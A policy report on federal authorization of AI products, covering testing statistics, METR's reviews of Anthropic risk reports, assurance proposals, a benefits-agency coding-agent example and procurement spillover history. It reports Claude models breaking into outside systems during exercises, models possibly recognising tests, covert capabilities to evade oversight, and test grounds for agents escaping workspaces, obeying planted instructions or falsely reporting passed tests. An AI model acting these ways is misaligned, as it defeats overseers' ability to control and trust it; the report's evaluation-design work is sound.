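If a model fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that confidence, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 put it below about one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials.

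One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who allows for one failure needs about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

These limits hold only for conditions like those in the test. Three thousand rewordings of one question are not 3,000 independent trials. An attacker will look for inputs that make the model fail rather than choose them at random. And if the model can detect that it is being tested, the trials measure only how it behaves in tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because training improved them or because they recognized the evaluation. More trials of the same kind would not settle the question.

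Testers can also be wrong about their own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth case was discovered when staff were gathering records for an outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

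Unlike the model, a test environment can be inspected the way FedRAMP's assessors inspect a cloud service. An authorization office should require that inspection before it accepts any test results.

### What METR could and could not conclude about Anthropic's models

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Its reviews of Anthropic are some of the best evidence of how much an outsider can establish.

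Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its first claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which would let them evade oversight unnoticed. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because the absence of observed sabotage is reassuring only if the developer would have noticed sabotage. Anthropic admits that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

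Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

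If a model is judged safe because it can't do much damage, that judgment no longer holds once a more capable model replaces it. An authorization based on this reasoning would therefore not last long.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model can't do something. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on other evidence, some of it from Anthropic. By November, METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

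Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't verify its factual claims. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

#### More access, and more redactions

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

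METR's first assessment with high access, published on November 5, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had seen the redacted material, but much of it still had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

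In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). An authorization office would need to decide in advance how to treat a finding like "plausible". If crossing the threshold brings stricter requirements, the office could apply them whenever a developer can't show that its model is below the threshold.

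Unlike the public, a government office could read the unredacted evidence, as FedRAMP does with confidential security files. Private buyers would have to trust the office's judgement.

#### Approving the file or approving the product

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

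An official with the same file would have had good reason to think that the product was safe but the application was inadequate. That official should refuse the application until the developer supplies better evidence, because otherwise developers have little reason to collect it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check the reasoning. Her case is strong for loss of control but applies much less to narrow claims, such as that an agent never writes to files outside its assigned folder. An authorization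 could start by testing such claims while researchers work on the harder ones.

### Three proposals

#### Auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues would have accredited outsiders audit the developer as a whole. Their audits would cover models that the company uses only internally, as well as its computing hardware and the way it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

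- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.
- Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at risks across the whole company.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

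Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of decisions. To protect secrets, access to the most sensitive documents could be limited to a few members of the team, who would read them on the company's premises. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers, though the company could correct factual errors.

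Each finding would include its assumptions and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor for smaller changes between reviews. Brundage and colleagues would require audits for government purchases and would also require leading AI companies that sell to the government to carry explicit insurance for AI risks.

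This approach suits risks that arise inside the developer, such as stolen weights or a model that sabotages research. A pensions office would learn very little from it about whether an assistant can calculate a pension.

#### Arguing for one system

Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, start with a single system. Its developer must justify the overall claim that, within a defined scope, the system will do what users need without unacceptable risk for as long as they use it. The argument and evidence for this claim make up an assurance case. The system counts as "assured" only when the people with a stake in it have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case.

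The team works in three phases: planning how it will establish the claim, gathering evidence and making the case, and keeping the case valid after release by monitoring and retesting the system. It can reuse existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents as evidence, which avoids repeating tests. Officials approve the work at set points.

This method makes the developer explain why a test result supports a conclusion, much as FedRAMP 20x asks vendors why a measurement is good evidence of security. But the framework lets the developer choose the risk-assessment methods and sets no common pass mark. Two programmes could accept very different evidence for similar products, and a third would then find it hard to reuse either decision. The planned templates and the suggested shared database of common hazards would help.

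#### Licensing one deployment by computer

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate that would cover one deployment. The paper defines a deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human oversight, technical controls and intended use. The certificate would apply in one field, such as healthcare, and in one jurisdiction.

The deployment would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Each score would have to reach a threshold, so a system with excellent results but no reliable off switch would fail. In safety-critical fields, even the lower end of each score's margin of error would have to reach the threshold. The decision would be approval, approval with conditions, or denial. The certifying authority would sign the certificate digitally and could later suspend or revoke it.

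Saparning's formula defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but its rule approves deployments that score *above* the threshold. Taken literally, it would approve the most dangerous systems and reject the safest. The scale was presumably meant to run the other way, and reversing it would be easy. Finding a test that puts a defensible number on "alignment" would be much harder. Even with access to Anthropic's private risk report, METR could only give a best guess.

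Saparning would also store a digital fingerprint of every piece of evidence. The fingerprint would show whether someone had altered a test report after the decision, but not whether the report was true in the first place.

#### How the proposals compare

| | Brundage and colleagues | Kapusta and colleagues | Saparning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the review | The developer, including its internal use of AI | One system within a defined scope | One deployment in one field and jurisdiction |
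| Result | An audit report at one of four levels | An argument that the people affected accept | Approval, conditional approval or denial |
| Main source of evidence | Outside auditors with access to company secrets | The developer and the programme's testers | Standard tests and a fixed set of documents |
| After a change | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail | The team retests at intervals or after events | The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate |
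| Status | Level 1 exists in practice; Levels 3 and 4 are research goals | A framework built on established safety methods, without templates yet | A "Paper Blueprint" |

Outside review of leading developers has been tried more than the other ideas, though developers volunteer for it and set many of the terms. Safety engineers have long used structured arguments like Kapusta and colleagues' for machinery and aircraft. Saparning's scores and certificates are still only a proposal. The proposals would work best together, with company audits for shared dangers, an assurance case for each product, and Saparning's rule that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another.

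### The choices an authorization office would face

An office could approve a model, a product built on it, or one use of that product. Testing every use from scratch would repeat a lot of work, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is much the same whichever agency buys it. But approving the model alone would ignore the filters and tools that a product adds to it. The office should keep one file on each model and another on each product, and let agencies reuse both. Each agency would then test only its own use, as it already issues its own authority to operate for a cloud service.

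The office could set pass marks for how often a system makes errors on a defined task, whether it stays within its permissions, whether it resists instructions planted in its inputs, and whether it reports truthfully on completed work. These are suitable because two testing laboratories could agree on what counts as a failure in each case. No existing test can support a pass mark for deception or hidden aims, so the office should instead ask developers for their evidence and have experts review it.

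FedRAMP's impact levels are based only on failures of data security, so they would rank some AI products too low. An agent that handles only public information but can send payments may do more damage than a chatbot that reads confidential files and drafts summaries for a human. The level should therefore rise with how much the system can do without a person's approval. Higher levels should also require more kinds of evidence, because a higher score on the same test might only mean that the developer trained for it.

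Governments already have some capacity to test AI systems. AISI runs hacking exercises on leading models with their safeguards off, to measure what a model could do if someone bypassed them. It also published an investigation of the Mythos 5 incident. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Its tests included how easily outsiders could hijack agents built on those models. Approving products for purchase would be a new job for both bodies, but government testers could reasonably handle the few leading models, and accredited firms could test the many products built on them.

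It would matter who pays those firms, as it does with FedRAMP's assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also propose standardizing contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm. METR avoided one conflict of interest when it reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, but Anthropic could still edit the summary of that review. An authorization office should let developers correct errors and request redactions, but should decide the final wording itself.

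The access a tester needs depends on what is being tested. A tester can measure a finished product's errors through the interface customers use. To find out what the model could do without its safeguards, the tester needs a version with them removed. Checking claims about training or internal monitoring requires records and interviews. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, and its preliminary assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An office that must refuse some products will need time to run more of the tests itself.

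A fixed expiry date is useful when approving things that change slowly, such as a company's procedures. Approval of the model should name a version and end when the vendor replaces that version.

### A coding agent for a benefits agency

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants an AI agent to update the old programs that calculate each payment. The agent reads a change in the rules, edits a copy of the code, runs tests and explains what it did. A programmer must approve every edit to the code. The agent cannot access claimants' records or the live payment system.

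The office would write down the grounds for refusal before testing began, so that nobody could relax them later to save a popular product.

| The vendor's claim | Evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates payment rules correctly. | It makes 400 rule changes for which the agency knows the right payments. | More errors get past the programmers than when staff write the changes. |
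| It stays inside its workspace. | An assessor inspects its permissions and runs 3,000 tasks in a copy of the agency's system, some with tempting ways out. | It gets out even once, or the permissions would let it reach live records. |
| It ignores instructions planted by outsiders. | Specialists spend two weeks hiding commands in bug reports and code comments. | An attack leaks code or gets harmful code past a programmer. |
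| It reports its work truthfully. | The assessor compares its explanations with the computer logs from the 3,000 tasks. | It reports more than one test as passed that it never ran or that failed. |
| Its host protects the agency's code. | The service has a FedRAMP authorization. | The authorization is missing or doesn't cover the agent. |
| Staff can stop it and undo its work. | The agency holds a timed drill. | Staff can't restore the previous code within an hour. |

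For the first claim, the programmers should review changes by the agent and by colleagues without knowing who wrote each one. The comparison matters because human programmers also make mistakes, and refusing an agent that makes fewer would leave claimants worse off. If the agency has published its code, the model's training data may include past changes, so some of the 400 should be new.

The second claim shows why testing alone isn't enough. A test of 3,000 tasks with no escapes would put the true rate below about one in 1,000. An agent that carries out 20,000 tasks a year could still escape up to about 20 times a year. The permissions therefore have to block any escape the agent attempts, and an assessor can check them directly. The assessor should also report failed attempts, since they show how much the agency is relying on the permissions.

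The third claim has no failure rate. Two weeks of unsuccessful attacks would show only that those specialists could not break the agent in that time. The approval should include no broader claim, because a criminal who spent longer might succeed.

For the fourth claim, one false report in 3,000 tasks would imply a true rate below about one in 630. The agency can accept that rate because programmers can rerun the tests themselves.

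If the agent failed one of these tests, the vendor could fix the problem and apply again. The office would retest the agent on new tasks, so that the vendor couldn't just train it on the old ones. The office could also approve a narrower use. For example, an agent that is vulnerable to planted instructions might still be safe to use on code and documents that outsiders can't edit.

#### When the vendor replaces the model

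Six months later, the vendor wants to switch to a new model. The approval names the old one, so the vendor has to give notice and keep the old model running while the assessor tests the new one. The evidence on permissions, hosting and the shutdown drill remains valid if the vendor hasn't changed those parts. The evidence for the other claims lapses because it was about the old model.

Running the 3,000 tasks again would cost $15,000, at $5 of computing each, and might take a few days. The two-week attack and the programmers' reviews would cost much more, but the office shouldn't skip them just because the automated tests went well. It may also need harder tasks. A more capable model could find ways out of the workspace that the old one didn't, and tasks that were difficult for the old model may now be too easy to reveal anything.

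If the new model passes, the office adds it to the approval; otherwise, the agency keeps the old one. The vendor may eventually withdraw the old model, so the agency needs enough programmers to do the work without the agent for a while. When the agency decides whether to buy, it should count the cost of keeping them against the savings.

The rule against untested changes should have one exception. If someone finds a way to make the agent leak code, the vendor should be able to block it the same day and have the fix tested afterwards.

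A second benefits agency could reuse most of this file. It would have to check its own permissions and repeat the test of payment rules, since its rules are different. It could rely on the attack exercise and the comparison of reports with logs if it used the same version of the product in a similar way.

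## Do requirements set for government purchases spread to the rest of the market?

An authorization like the one for the benefits agency's coding agent would protect that agency even if no other buyer asked for the same tests. Advocates hope it would also lead vendors to test and document the products they sell to everyone. Purchasing rules seem to have had this effect before, mostly when the requirement was cheap to meet and private buyers benefited from it.

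### Four routes to other buyers

A requirement could reach buyers it doesn't bind by four routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | What should happen if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One product line for all customers | The commercial product changes along with the government one | The vendor launches a government edition and leaves the ordinary product alone |
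| Shared assessors and skills | More people learn to do the tests, and private buyers hire them | Assessors work only on government applications |
| Copying by private buyers | Banks or hospitals write the requirement into their own contracts | They keep asking for something else |
| Adoption by other governments | States or other countries accept the same approval | Each writes its own rules and repeats the tests |

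A purchasing rule can also do harm outside the government. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, note that government demand can crowd out private buyers when supply is limited. If only a few firms can test AI models well, a federal mandate could leave a hospital waiting for an assessor. A sharp pass mark can also lead suppliers to do just enough to pass when they would otherwise have done better.

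### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel's paper is also the best causal study of spillover. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which a non-profit organization runs. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether those developers registered more buildings for LEED anyway.

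Cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have misled. The authors matched each one with cities of similar size where a similar share of drivers owned a Toyota Prius, a sign of local environmental feeling. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or environmental voting. The authors then estimated

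*Y*ᵢ = α + β · *Exposure*ᵢ + γ · *X*ᵢ + εᵢ

where *Y* is the number of private buildings in city *i* registered by 2008, *Exposure* is the number of years the city had had its rule, and *X* stands for other characteristics of the city. The coefficient β is the number of extra private buildings that went with each year of the rule.

| Extra for each year of the rule | Cities with a rule | Their neighbours without one |
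|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30% of the average total) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Building professionals accredited in LEED | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

Each year of the rule was also associated with 0.56 extra government buildings, so there were almost four extra private registrations for every extra government one. Registrations rose in neighbouring cities too. Faster permits for green developers might explain some of the rise in a city with a green rule, but its officials had no say over permits in neighbouring cities.

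The evidence from tracking each city over time is weaker. Registrations still rose after cities adopted a rule, but the increase was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 26 such cities. The increase in neighbouring cities was significant, but professionals there had been getting accredited faster than those in comparable cities even before the rule took effect. Public debate about the coming rule might explain this, but so might another local trend that the matching missed.

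The paper suggests that the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Architects had little reason to study LEED without clients who wanted it, and developers avoided it while few architects knew how to do it. By requiring LEED for its own buildings, a city became the architects' first client. The effect wasn't larger in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED. It also wasn't larger in small markets with little competition, as it should have been if the rules had mainly lowered prices.

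The study tested the deadlock more directly by using rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. These should affect a local developer only by increasing the supply of trained professionals who work across the region. More professionals did lead to more private registrations. In a separate test, each private registration led to about three more professionals.

AI testing may be in a similar deadlock, since laboratories hesitate to hire specialists before developers will pay for them. But buildings had advantages that AI lacks. Simcoe and Toffel report that the government accounts for 26 per cent of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and cite studies in which LEED buildings earned 3 to 5 per cent more rent. The extra design and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. They warn against applying their results where the government buys little, the buyer gains little directly,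 or the standard is already mature. They also counted registrations, which only declare an intention to certify, and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

Other studies offer similar evidence on narrower questions. Simcoe and Toffel cite work by Kenneth Corts, who found that when governments bought cars that could run on ethanol, more local filling stations sold it. More recently, Chiappinelli, Dalò and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies that won federal contracts for sustainable products. They found that winning these contracts reduced a company's emissions relative to its size and raised its productivity, and they saw no sign that the government sales displaced private ones. This suggests that a contract can change how a whole company works, but it doesn't show whether competitors without a contract followed.

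### What happened in computing

#### Energy Star computers

In the early 1990s most desktop computers had no sleep mode, so they kept drawing power when left on overnight. In June 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star, a voluntary label for computers that switched themselves to 30 watts or less when idle, about 70 per cent below normal use. Manufacturers had told the agency there was no demand for such machines, according to ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012). One company had dropped the idea after its marketing department advised against it.

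In April 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy only computers that met the Energy Star standard. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), reasoned that the government was the world's largest buyer of computer equipment and could greatly speed up the move to efficient models. It applied to purchases after October 18, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*. By the end of 1994 all the major manufacturers had joined the Energy Star program, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 models, including printers. *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* reports that participation "skyrocketed" almost overnight after the order.

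This is the most encouraging of the computing cases, but the order may not have caused all of the change. *Asleep on the job* reports that EPA had persuaded 18 firms, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, to make their computers more efficient before the logo came into use in June 1993. Many government buyers also seem to have ignored such rules. After Congress wrote them into law in 2005, the Alliance to Save Energy examined 164 government solicitations and found that only 7 per cent fully complied. Manufacturers may have responded to the announcement of the order before knowing whether agencies would obey it.

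The requirement was also unusually easy to spread because factories make the same computer for everyone and the buyer saves on electricity. In 2001 President Bush ordered agencies to prefer devices that use no more than one watt on standby. Harris and colleagues say this change typically cost a dollar or less per device. They forecast that after five years other buyers would save about 17 times as much electricity as the government, though several of them worked for the Energy Department or its laboratory.

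Even an easy requirement met resistance when it conflicted with something buyers wanted more. By 1997, powerful new chips were making it hard for agencies to find compliant computers, according to Nextgov's *Pentium IIs noncompliant with EPA regs* (1997). Later versions of the standard also require manufacturers to ship computers with power-saving features switched on. An AI safeguard that vendors include but leave off by default would need a similar rule.

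#### The Orange Book

The Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983 required much more of vendors. It rated the security of computer systems in classes from D, the lowest, to A1. A system in class C2 had to record users' actions and let users control who could open their files. Systems in class B1 and above also had to enforce secrecy rules that users couldn't override, so that a program handling secret data could not copy it to a file that people without clearance could read.

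Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, recalls that the Orange Book ratings were meant to help government buyers but also promised to benefit the whole industry. Officials expected vendors to start at C2 and climb as demand grew, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it. Multics, one of the two systems that succeeded, got its B2 rating in 1985, but the National Academies describe its commercial history as discouraging.

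The lower Orange Book classes, such as C2, did better. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluators completed 24 evaluations from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, though some products were evaluated more than once. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so private customers got the same features. Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, says it is an open question whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

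He concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. Private companies had no use for the stricter secrecy rules. Evaluators also wanted design documents, so vendors hired people to write them, but the vendors' own engineers didn't use them. *Musings on a Book of Orange* describes the same practice under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in 1999.

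The Common Criteria spread to other governments. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results, so vendors didn't have to repeat them. But according to Lipner, certified products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014, the American branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

#### Validated cryptography

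FIPS 140 is the federal standard for the tested encryption modules that FedRAMP asks about. US law requires only federal agencies to use such standards, but *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) reports that industry bodies often base their own standards on them. It attributes this to the government's buying power, looser export controls and new laws. Between 1996 and 2004, laws and payment card rules also pushed hospitals, banks and shops to encrypt their data, so nobody can say how much government purchasing alone contributed.

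The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and the testing of products that use it have spread to different extents. NIST chose AES after a public competition that invited experts around the world to attack the candidates, and anyone could use the winner free of charge. Companies had distrusted its predecessor because the National Security Agency was secretly involved in the design. Leech and colleagues surveyed organizations that use or sell encryption, and 74 of them reported benefits worth 29 times what the programme had cost NIST. Their estimate of about $250 billion in benefits for the whole economy depends on extrapolating from this small group, and NIST commissioned the study. Still, AES spread, and its openness and price probably helped as much as federal purchasing.

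Private buyers have less reason than agencies to want the testing. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* tells agencies to treat data protected by an untested module as unencrypted. A bank doesn't have to do the same, and many products have a separate "FIPS mode" that government customers switch on. Testing can also delay repairs, so a private customer might be safer with a repaired but untested version. In 2019 Dominic Rizzo, a Google engineer, said that fixing a vulnerability had meant months of recertification. A year later NIST was reporting a significant backlog, and *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* acknowledges that reviews have struggled to keep pace.

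NIST based the latest version, FIPS 140-3, on an international standard, so a manufacturer can now use one set of test results in several countries.

#### Software attestations

The attestation rule for software had little time to spread. The White House announced it in September 2022 but did not approve a standard form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Vought withdrew the requirement 22 months later. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the main federal purchasing regulation, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) explains.

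Lipner, by now executive director of the industry group SAFECode, disputes Vought's claim that the rule was burdensome, arguing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met it already. If so, the rule would mainly have affected companies with weaker programmes. He also valued having one form that satisfied the whole government. Vought now lets each agency write its own terms, including a right to ask for a list of a product's software components, so vendors may have to answer different questions for different agencies. There seems to be no public evidence that private buyers adopted the form.

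### Has FedRAMP spread?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) meets some government requirements in its ordinary American data centres and others only in its separate GovCloud. The ordinary data centres, in the east and west, have approval at the Moderate level, while GovCloud has approval at High. Commercial customers use the ordinary data centres too, so they get at least some of the safeguards that the government asked for.

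AWS is only one example, and it has other reasons for a separate cloud, such as customers who want only Americans to handle their data. But Microsoft's GCC High is also a separate product at the High level, and some vendors GAO questioned ran duplicate security functions for government and commercial customers. Vendors seem more willing to apply moderate requirements than strict ones to their commercial products, much as they were with the Orange Book.

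There is less evidence that private buyers have copied FedRAMP. Defence suppliers use cloud services that meet its Moderate requirements because their contracts oblige them to, and other companies more often ask for a SOC 2 report. A bank that insisted on FedRAMP would also have had few services to choose from for most of the programme's history.

#### GovRAMP and the states

State governments have copied FedRAMP more deliberately. GovRAMP, a non-profit programme called StateRAMP until early 2025, uses the same family of NIST controls to review cloud services for state and local governments. In April 2026, GovRAMP (2026) named 11 states that use it, including Texas, Arizona and Massachusetts.

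The programme can make a federal approval much more attractive to vendors. Under a Nevada policy that took effect in July 2026, a vendor with a FedRAMP authorization from the older Rev5 process can use a fast track if it starts within 30 days of winning a contract. A vendor with no verified status must enrol in a scheme that tracks its progress (Nevada Governor's Technology Office, 2026). All of Nevada's executive agencies can then reuse the result.

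States still keep some decisions for themselves. The Georgia Technology Authority's *GovRAMP Adoption* says agencies remain responsible for managing their own risks. The fast track runs only from FedRAMP approval to GovRAMP approval, and GovRAMP is still asking for a similar route in the other direction. A small company that starts by selling to a state may therefore have to repeat much of the work to sell to the federal government.

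GovRAMP is good evidence that other governments will adopt a federal scheme. It's weaker evidence about the private market, because states share many of the duties and worries of federal agencies.

### How much is the federal government worth to an AI company?

Total federal AI spending is hard to determine, partly because agencies buy AI as a feature of other software. For chat assistants, a rough upper estimate is $480 million a year, which assumes that each of the government's about two million civilian employees has a $20-a-month subscription.

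OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. If OpenAI won all of those employees as customers, they would bring in about 2.4 per cent of that sum. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If OpenAI earned the full amount in a single year, that would add another 1 per cent. These percentages are far below the government's 26 per cent share of building maintenance and repair, and OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since, which would make them smaller still.

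The prices agencies have paid are much lower. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants for $1 per agency for a year, and Google asked for 47 cents. The next month xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. At $1 each, a hundred agencies would bring in $100, while the vendors in GAO's sample spent $1.55 million on average to get a service through FedRAMP.

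AI companies want government customers for reasons other than this year's sales. They may expect agencies to renew at full price once staff depend on the product. A government customer may also reassure private buyers and win goodwill from officials who could regulate the company. These motives give the government some leverage, but they are hard to measure and could disappear quickly. The cheap deals also encourage the kind of dependence that made GCC High hard to refuse.

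A requirement shared by all public buyers would matter much more to an AI company than a federal requirement alone. Harris and colleagues put the whole public sector, including local governments, public schools and hospitals, at 10 to 20 per cent of the economy in most countries.

### When would a vendor comply everywhere?

A vendor that cares only about profit has three choices. It can apply the requirement to everything it sells, apply it only to a government edition, or give up government sales. Suppose that in a year

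- *G* is its profit from government customers before the cost of complying,
- *S* is the cost of complying in a separate edition,
- *A* is the cost of complying in every product, and
- *P* is the change in its profit from private customers if it complies everywhere.

*P* is positive if private customers will pay for the change, and negative if the change makes the product slower or later. The separate edition earns *G* − *S*, and complying everywhere earns *G* + *P* − *A*. The vendor complies everywhere if doing so earns more than the separate edition (*P* > *A* − *S*) and more than zero (*G* + *P* > *A*). The amounts below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

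| Requirement | *G* | *S* | *A* | *P* | Profit if separate | Profit if everywhere | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Americans may maintain the service | 20 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 15 | −10 | Separate edition |
| Stronger protection for model weights | 20 | 100 | 12 | 1 | −80 | 9 | Comply everywhere |
| Two months of tests before anyone may use a new model | 20 | 100 | 4 | −50 | −80 | −34 | Decline |
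| Full security review of a start-up | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | Decline |

In the second and third rows, a separate government edition is expensive because it would need its own model. That makes spillover possible, but it also means that profits from government sales have to cover the cost of changing the whole business. The vendor accepts the cheaper requirement, in the second row, for all its customers. It refuses the one in the third row because the tests, though inexpensive themselves, would delay its commercial releases and lose it sales.

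If a government wrote the third rule to cover only its own use, the vendor could sell the new model to everyone else immediately and give agencies the old one until the tests were finished. Agencies would be safer, but private customers would benefit only if the vendor fixed the problems the tests found.

The start-up could decide differently if a state or a large private customer accepted the same review, because its income would rise and its costs would barely change. Real companies also care about their reputation and their founders' beliefs, so some will comply at a loss or refuse a profitable contract.

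### Practices in training and practices added later

Some safety work shapes the model that all customers share. Before or during training, a developer can remove instructions for making weapons from the data, teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and guard the weights against theft. Private customers benefit from this work without asking for it, and maintaining a version with weaker safeguards for commercial use would usually cost more than it saved.

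Safeguards added around the finished model, such as filters, activity logs and rules about where data is stored, are easy to limit to one customer, so a requirement for them will spread only if private customers also want them.

Refusals fall somewhere between the two. A developer can train a finished model a little more for one group of customers, at a small fraction of the original cost. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. A developer could use the same method to make only the government's model stricter. Filtering the data before the main training run is harder to confine to the government's model, because undoing it would require a lot of new training.

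Other buyers don't automatically learn the results of government tests. If a government laboratory finds a dangerous ability in a model that the government and other customers both use, and the developer fixes it, everyone gets a safer model. But a bank choosing between two models wouldn't know about the test unless someone published the result. The government could require a public summary as a condition of approval. The developer could write one with little effort, though a poor result might reduce its sales.

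## What legal and political limits does the lever have?

A president who wants agencies to buy only tested AI needs legal authority to order it. The usual source is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets presidents set purchasing policy to promote "economy" or "efficiency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2012).

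Presidents have read those two words broadly. According to JD Supra, they have used the Act to make contractors run affirmative action programmes, obey immigration laws and follow wage guidelines meant to fight inflation. In *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, the law firm Wiley suggests that presidents impose such policies on contractors alone usually because they cannot get Congress to enact them for the whole country.

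### How close a link do courts require?

Many courts have asked whether a policy has a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19 mostly failed that test, according to *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*. The government argued that limiting the spread of the virus would improve contract performance, but *What Remains of the COVID 19 Vaccination Mandate* explains that courts found this connection too weak. Several also applied the major questions doctrine, which holds that Congress must speak clearly before the executive does something so significant.

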